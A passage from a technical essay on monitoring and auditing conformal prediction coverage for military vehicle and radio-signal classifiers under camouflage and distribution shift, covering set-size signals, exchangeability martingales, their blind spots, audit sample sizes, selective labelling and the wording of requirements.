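Set size can be monitored without labels, but monitoring it can miss a loss of coverage. Sets tend to grow when a classifier is uncertain, but a classifier that mistakes a tank under a cover for a truck can return just {truck}, as it would for a real truck. In Lee's supply-chain tasks and in Kasa and Taylor's noisy photographs, the average set shrank as coverage fell.

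Very small prediction sets can prove that coverage has been lost, even if none of the true labels are known. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calibrated a classifier of human actions on one dataset and tested it on another, recorded with a different sensor. Nominal coverage was 90%, but the average set held only 0.72 labels, so at least 28% of the sets were empty. An empty set never contains the true label, so coverage could be at most 72%. Actual coverage was 50%, and almost zero for the worst class.

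Large sets are harder to interpret. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) calibrated a search-and-rescue (SAR) robot's terrain classifier on patches of simulated images and tested it on 11,413 patches from photographs of the same disaster arena. With APS scores, every prediction set contained all five labels at nominal coverage levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. Measured coverage was therefore 100%, even though the classifier's top label was right for only 58% of the patches.

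The prediction sets included every label because the classifier was extremely confident. It gave nearly all its probability to one label, so the true label's APS score was almost exactly 1 whether or not the classifier had chosen correctly. In calibration, 87% of the scores were within a ten-millionth of 1, and the threshold came out at 1, which admits every label. The sets were also full on simulated test images, so Argüello Ron and colleagues attribute the problem to the distribution of scores rather than the move from simulation to reality. A monitor that treated full sets as a sign of attack would have raised false alarms constantly.

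### Alarms that need no labels

A more principled way to monitor a stream of inputs is to use an exchangeability martingale, which is the running capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that the data are not exchangeable. *Conformal e-testing* (2020) dates the conformal version to 2003. One version works on unlabelled images.

1. Compute a score that needs no true label, such as one minus the classifier's highest probability.
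2. Find the share of all images so far, including the new one, that score at least as high. With a random rule for ties, this share, called a p-value, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the data are exchangeable, whatever the earlier p-values were.
3. Multiply the capital, which starts at 1, by the payout of a bet on the p-value. The gambler must choose the bet beforehand, and its average payout under exchangeability must be 1.
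4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a chosen level C.

The bet might triple the capital if the new image is among the highest-scoring tenth and multiply it by 7/9 otherwise. This is fair under exchangeability, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. The probability that the capital ever reaches C is then at most 1/C. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching C would profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. As *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, an alarm that sounds when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of sounding falsely, however long the monitor runs.

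If new camouflage puts 30% of the images in the highest-scoring tenth, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(7/9) = 0.154 per image. The capital then reaches 100 after about 30 images, provided most of the images used for comparison predate the change.

*Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale* (Dong, Bresson and Boström, 2025) applies the idea to deliberately perturbed images. The method computes the scores from embeddings, a network's internal numerical summaries of an image, and adds two measures to make the test more sensitive. The paper reports that the test efficiently detected three standard kinds of attack in sequences of images.

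The test needs a sequence of suspicious images to detect an attack. With the bet above, even four in a row raise the capital only to 81, so a missile launcher that appears once cannot set off the alarm. An opponent can also delay the alarm by attacking only some of the images. If one image in ten is attacked, and all the attacked images score in the highest tenth, the best possible bet on scores in that tenth still needs about 126 images on average to set off the alarm.

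In *Conformal Shield*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to detect attacks on radio signals by monitoring the prediction sets themselves. They assumed that a perturbation usually raises the probabilities of several wrong labels without making any one of them dominant. They tested perturbations with 1% to 100% of the signal's power. Average set size rose clearly with power under two strong attack methods, but it hardly changed under a weaker method or at low power.

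Wen and colleagues therefore added a second indicator, which combines the evidence for each label over all the slices of one transmission. It changed visibly even at 1% power. But they reported no false-alarm rate and attacked only modulations that the classifier normally recognised well. Their assumption also fails when an attack produces one confident wrong label, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

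### Why an alarm does not measure lost coverage

The 1% limit applies only while the data are exchangeable. Rain, a change of season or 50 recordings of the same radar also break exchangeability, so the gambler's capital can grow while coverage stays at 90%. In simulations, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that conformal martingales behaved similarly under slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift, and consistently detected only sharp changes. The capital can also fall again after a while, as the changed data become typical. An opponent who repaints a few vehicles each week might therefore never trigger the alarm.

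*WATCH* (2025) weights the data for covariate shift before any betting, to reduce alarms about harmless shifts. A moderate shift may be harmful until enough data has arrived to estimate the weights. The weighting should help when the terrain changes, but if a disguise never occurred in calibration, there are no examples of it to weight.

The absence of an alarm can be harmless or dangerous, depending on what the monitor scores. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) simulates a forecaster who predicts one quantity from another and learns the true value each time. When the averages of both quantities moved from 0 to 2, the monitor's capital, which measures evidence that the data have changed, grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. When the averages moved to 20 and 10, a far larger change, the capital fell. The larger change followed the relation between the quantities that the forecaster already used,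 so the scores kept their distribution and the prediction intervals kept their coverage and width.

This is reassuring only if the monitor scores true labels. A monitor of unlabelled images tracks the classifier's confidence in "truck", which can stay the same when the vehicle is actually a tank. Hallberg Szabadváry warns that an adversary who knows which score the monitor uses might design a change to escape detection. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) constructs such a case by matching the scores of handwritten letters to those of digits so closely that the martingale did not detect the letters.

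Whether a detector finds a change can have almost nothing to do with how much the change reduces accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies foundation models for tabular data, changed the relation between inputs and labels without changing the inputs. On nine of ten datasets, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet detection stayed practically at its no-change level. Changes in the class proportions barely affected accuracy, but the detector found them whenever they noticeably altered the inputs.

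### What unlabelled data cannot settle

At El Alamein, the British put up many of their truck-shaped covers before the tanks arrived, then moved the tanks under them at night and put dummies in the old positions. Aerial photographs from before and after the move could look the same. A better detector would not have helped a German analyst who had only those photographs, because they contained no evidence of the move.

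Han and colleagues prove a general version of this. Two possible worlds can have the same labelled calibration data and the same field images. In the first, every image with a truck's outline shows a truck; in the second, some show tanks. Tank scores are higher in the second world, so covering tanks there requires a higher tank threshold. A method without field labels receives the same data in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it covers the hidden tanks in the second, it also adds "tank" to the prediction sets for real trucks in the first, making those sets larger than necessary.

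The result holds when the designer assumes nothing about the change. If the designer knows that the change is pure covariate shift or pure label shift, the two worlds can't both be possible, and unlabelled data may be enough to reveal whether coverage has been lost. But an opponent has no reason to keep to either kind of shift, and the designer can't confirm from the unlabelled data that they have.

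In their radio study, Zhang and colleagues find a similar limit for PhyCal, which simulates noise and fading to imitate field signals. Their error formula implies that coverage is correct if either the field signals are a mixture of the simulated ones or the model that predicts where the true label ranks is accurate in the field. If both conditions fail, no choice of mixture can guarantee correct coverage without labels, unless the classifier is insensitive to the change.

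Their tests include one change that the simulation could not imitate and another that the monitor barely detected. When the receiver moved from 6 metres to 1 metre away, PhyCal measured cleaner signals than before and made no correction. Coverage stayed between 77% and 82% on three networks, but was close to 90% on another. Long echoes shifted PhyCal's measure of signal quality by at most 0.12 standard deviations, less than half the 0.25 needed to trigger a correction, and coverage averaged about 84%.

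Whether a monitor detects a change depends largely on what it measures. When the receiver was moved from 1 metre away to 6 metres, PhyCal's measure dropped by 1.39 standard deviations, but one based on 15 classical signal statistics dropped by only 0.13, so a designer who had chosen the classical statistics would have seen a stable link.

### How many confirmed cases an audit needs

An audit avoids these limits by finding out the true labels of a random sample of field images and counting how many prediction sets missed them. Suppose analysts accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when coverage is still 90%, and want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. The usual normal approximation gives the number of cases:

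n = (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the target chances of 5% for a false alarm and 80% for detection. With 70 cases, the analysts raise the alarm at 12 or more misses. By exact calculation, the chance of a false alarm is then 4.4% and the chance of detection is 77%. To reach 80%, they need 78 cases and a threshold of 13 misses.

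An audit of eight cases is enough to detect a fall in coverage to 50%, with the alarm raised at three misses, but detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250 cases. A small audit is therefore worth doing even when a large one isn't feasible, because it would reveal the worst losses measured in earlier experiments.

These figures assume that true coverage was exactly 90% before the change. If the designer calibrated on only 99 images, coverage may have been several points lower from the start, and the chance of an alarm at 12 misses in 70 rises to 9% even if the opponent changes nothing. Coverage may really be below 90% when such an alarm occurs, but the cause is an unlucky calibration set.

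The sample must also contain enough examples of the class that matters. If tanks make up 10% of the vehicles, a random sample needs about 700 vehicles to include 70 tanks. If launchers make up 1%, it needs about 7,000 to include 70 launchers, so the analysts would have to seek out launchers instead of sampling at random.

Analysts can also use a betting test here if they want to check the result after every case. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) limits the false-alarm probability of a running test that checks whether an error rate stays below a chosen level. For a 10% miss rate, the test could start with a capital of 1, double it at each miss and multiply it by 8/9 at each success. If the miss rate stays at or below 10%, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 and raises an alarm is at most 5%. The alarm takes about 70 confirmed cases on average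 if coverage has dropped to 80%, and about 11 if it has dropped to 50%.

Repairing the thresholds takes more labels than detecting the loss. Han and colleagues describe an audit that sets a new threshold for each class and, with 95% confidence, covers every class at 90% or more. For 60 classes, it needs at least 74 labelled examples per class for all the thresholds to be finite. The same formula gives 49 for each of the four vehicle classes, or 196 in total. At these minimum sizes, each threshold is the highest score in the sample. In their action-recognition test, with 79 examples per class, the prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-wise calibration on field data. With 149, they were 2.3 times as large.

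*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) splits a small labelled sample of field data into two parts. One part is used to train an audit model, which predicts from the input and the classifier's confidence whether the old classifier will be right. The other part is used to set a new threshold for scores that take this prediction into account. This guarantees average coverage without assuming anything about how the field data differ from the original training data. In the paper's experiments, the method covered difficult inputs substantially better than existing methods did.

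Using half of 70 labelled images to train the audit model leaves only 35 to set the threshold, which raises the standard deviation of true coverage from 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues mention as a motivating case fraud detection, where fraudsters keep changing their methods. As with any calibration on field data, the guarantee lasts only until the opponent's behaviour changes again.

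### Labels that arrive late and selectively

Armies learn what a target was from battle damage assessment, captured equipment, prisoners and later reconnaissance. These sources can disagree for a long time. In September 1999, NATO counted successful strikes on 93 Serbian tanks in Kosovo. In May 2000, *Newsweek* reported that US Air Force investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks. The result of a coverage audit that relied on such labels would have been open to the same dispute.

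Misses accumulate while analysts wait for labels. Suppose the system sees 100 vehicles a day, analysts pick five of them at random, and each confirmation takes ten days. After a change, the seventieth label arrives on day 24. If coverage has fallen from 90% to 80%, the system has by then missed about 240 more vehicles than it would have at 90% coverage. If analysts test the latest 70 labeled cases earlier, when half of them still predate the change, they have little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting the drop.

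Selection is worse than delay, because more cases do not cure it. An army examines what it has attacked, and it attacks what it has recognised. A tank reported as {truck} may drive away, and nobody ever learns that the set was wrong. Let c be true coverage, v the chance that analysts confirm a vehicle whose set was right, and w the same chance for a vehicle whose set was wrong. Then

measured coverage = c·v / (c·v + (1 − c)·w)

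With c = 80%, v = 30% and w = 10%, measured coverage is 92%. The system would appear to exceed its target in the audit while missing twice as many vehicles as the target allows.

The remedy is to draw the sample before anyone knows which vehicles will be easy to confirm, and then to report those that nobody could confirm. If analysts pick 100 images, confirm 70 and find the true label in 63 of those prediction sets, coverage of the 100 is between 63% and 93%, depending on the other 30. That range is too wide to show that the system still works, but reporting only the 63 out of 70, or 90%, would hide the uncertainty. Sending a drone back to look at some of the unconfirmed vehicles would do more to narrow the range than another hundred easy confirmations.

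### Wording a coverage requirement

A designer can easily meet a contract that requires only "90% coverage" by calibrating and testing on random halves of one collection of photographs, or by returning every possible label for every photograph. Average coverage can also exceed 90% while coverage of one class is far lower. When Han and colleagues calibrated on clip art of 65 kinds of object and tested on photographs, average coverage was 98%, but coverage of the worst class was 19%.

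Zhang and colleagues list four aims for a radio receiver. Average coverage should be close to nominal, the sets should be small, coverage should be even across noise levels, and hard classes should not lose coverage for the sake of the average. Against an opponent, a requirement must also specify what the opponent may do and how long the result stays valid. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

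| Element | Possible wording for the vehicle classifier | What "90% coverage" would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 90% by day, at dusk and at night, each tested separately | Good results by day hide poor ones at dusk |
| Opponent's permitted changes | A friendly team may use any listed net or cover and rearrange it 20 times per vehicle after seeing the output | Nets hung at random take the place of an opponent who searches |
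| Class-wise floor | At least 80% for every class, shown with 95% confidence | Trucks make up for missed tanks |
| Set size | At most two labels on average, and all four for at most 5% of images | Full sets pass |
| Unlisted or unlabelled targets | Count as misses | Evaluators leave out what the system cannot handle |
| Expiry | The threshold lapses after 60 days or at the first confirmed new disguise, unless a fresh audit passes | An old result stands after the opponent has changed |

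The row on unlabelled targets addresses a problem that Argüello Ron and colleagues observed in a second model on their robot. This model labels terrain and objects in an image and leaves a pixel blank when its confidence is low. It labelled only 1% of the pixels in the photographs, down from 6% in simulation. Of the labelled pixels that could be scored, 98.5% were correct, so an acceptance test that measured only accuracy would have passed the model.

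Requiring a minimum coverage for each class makes the trial larger. To show with 95% confidence that coverage of tanks is above 80%, the testers can examine 82 tanks and accept at most 10 misses. A system with a true coverage of 90% in every class passes this test for one class 81% of the time, but for all four classes only 42% of the time. To be fairly sure of passing, the designer would have to aim for about 95% coverage in every class, which makes the prediction sets larger. Testing all four classes separately by day, at dusk and at night takes 984 images, not counting any needed to test the friendly team's disguises.

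An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed loss can last, but the opponent can still change tactics the day after an audit. Tying the expiry to events as well as dates helps only if someone reports the events. For example, a unit that finds an unfamiliar cover on a captured tank would need a quick way to tell the people responsible for the classifier.

### What official guidance asks

American, British and NATO AI principles call for continued testing, but none specifies a coverage level, a minimum for each class or an expiry date. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles and NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use both call for AI systems to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout their life cycles. Britain's 2022 principles add that the Ministry of Defence must regularly review and test the limits within which a system performs acceptably, particularly when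 it is used in a new context.

More detailed documents followed in 2024. The Pentagon issued DoDM 5000.101, a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that puts the ministry's principles into practice, and NATO called for an alliance-wide arrangement for testing and evaluation in its revised AI strategy. In civilian work, Argüello Ron and colleagues relate their results to the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

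American law defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions, and Directive 3000.09 calls for evidence against adaptive adversaries. Both give a tester good grounds to insist on a friendly team that is allowed to study the classifier and respond to it. Neither specifies how many disguised tanks to examine or how many misses to accept, so the programme's own requirement has to set those numbers.
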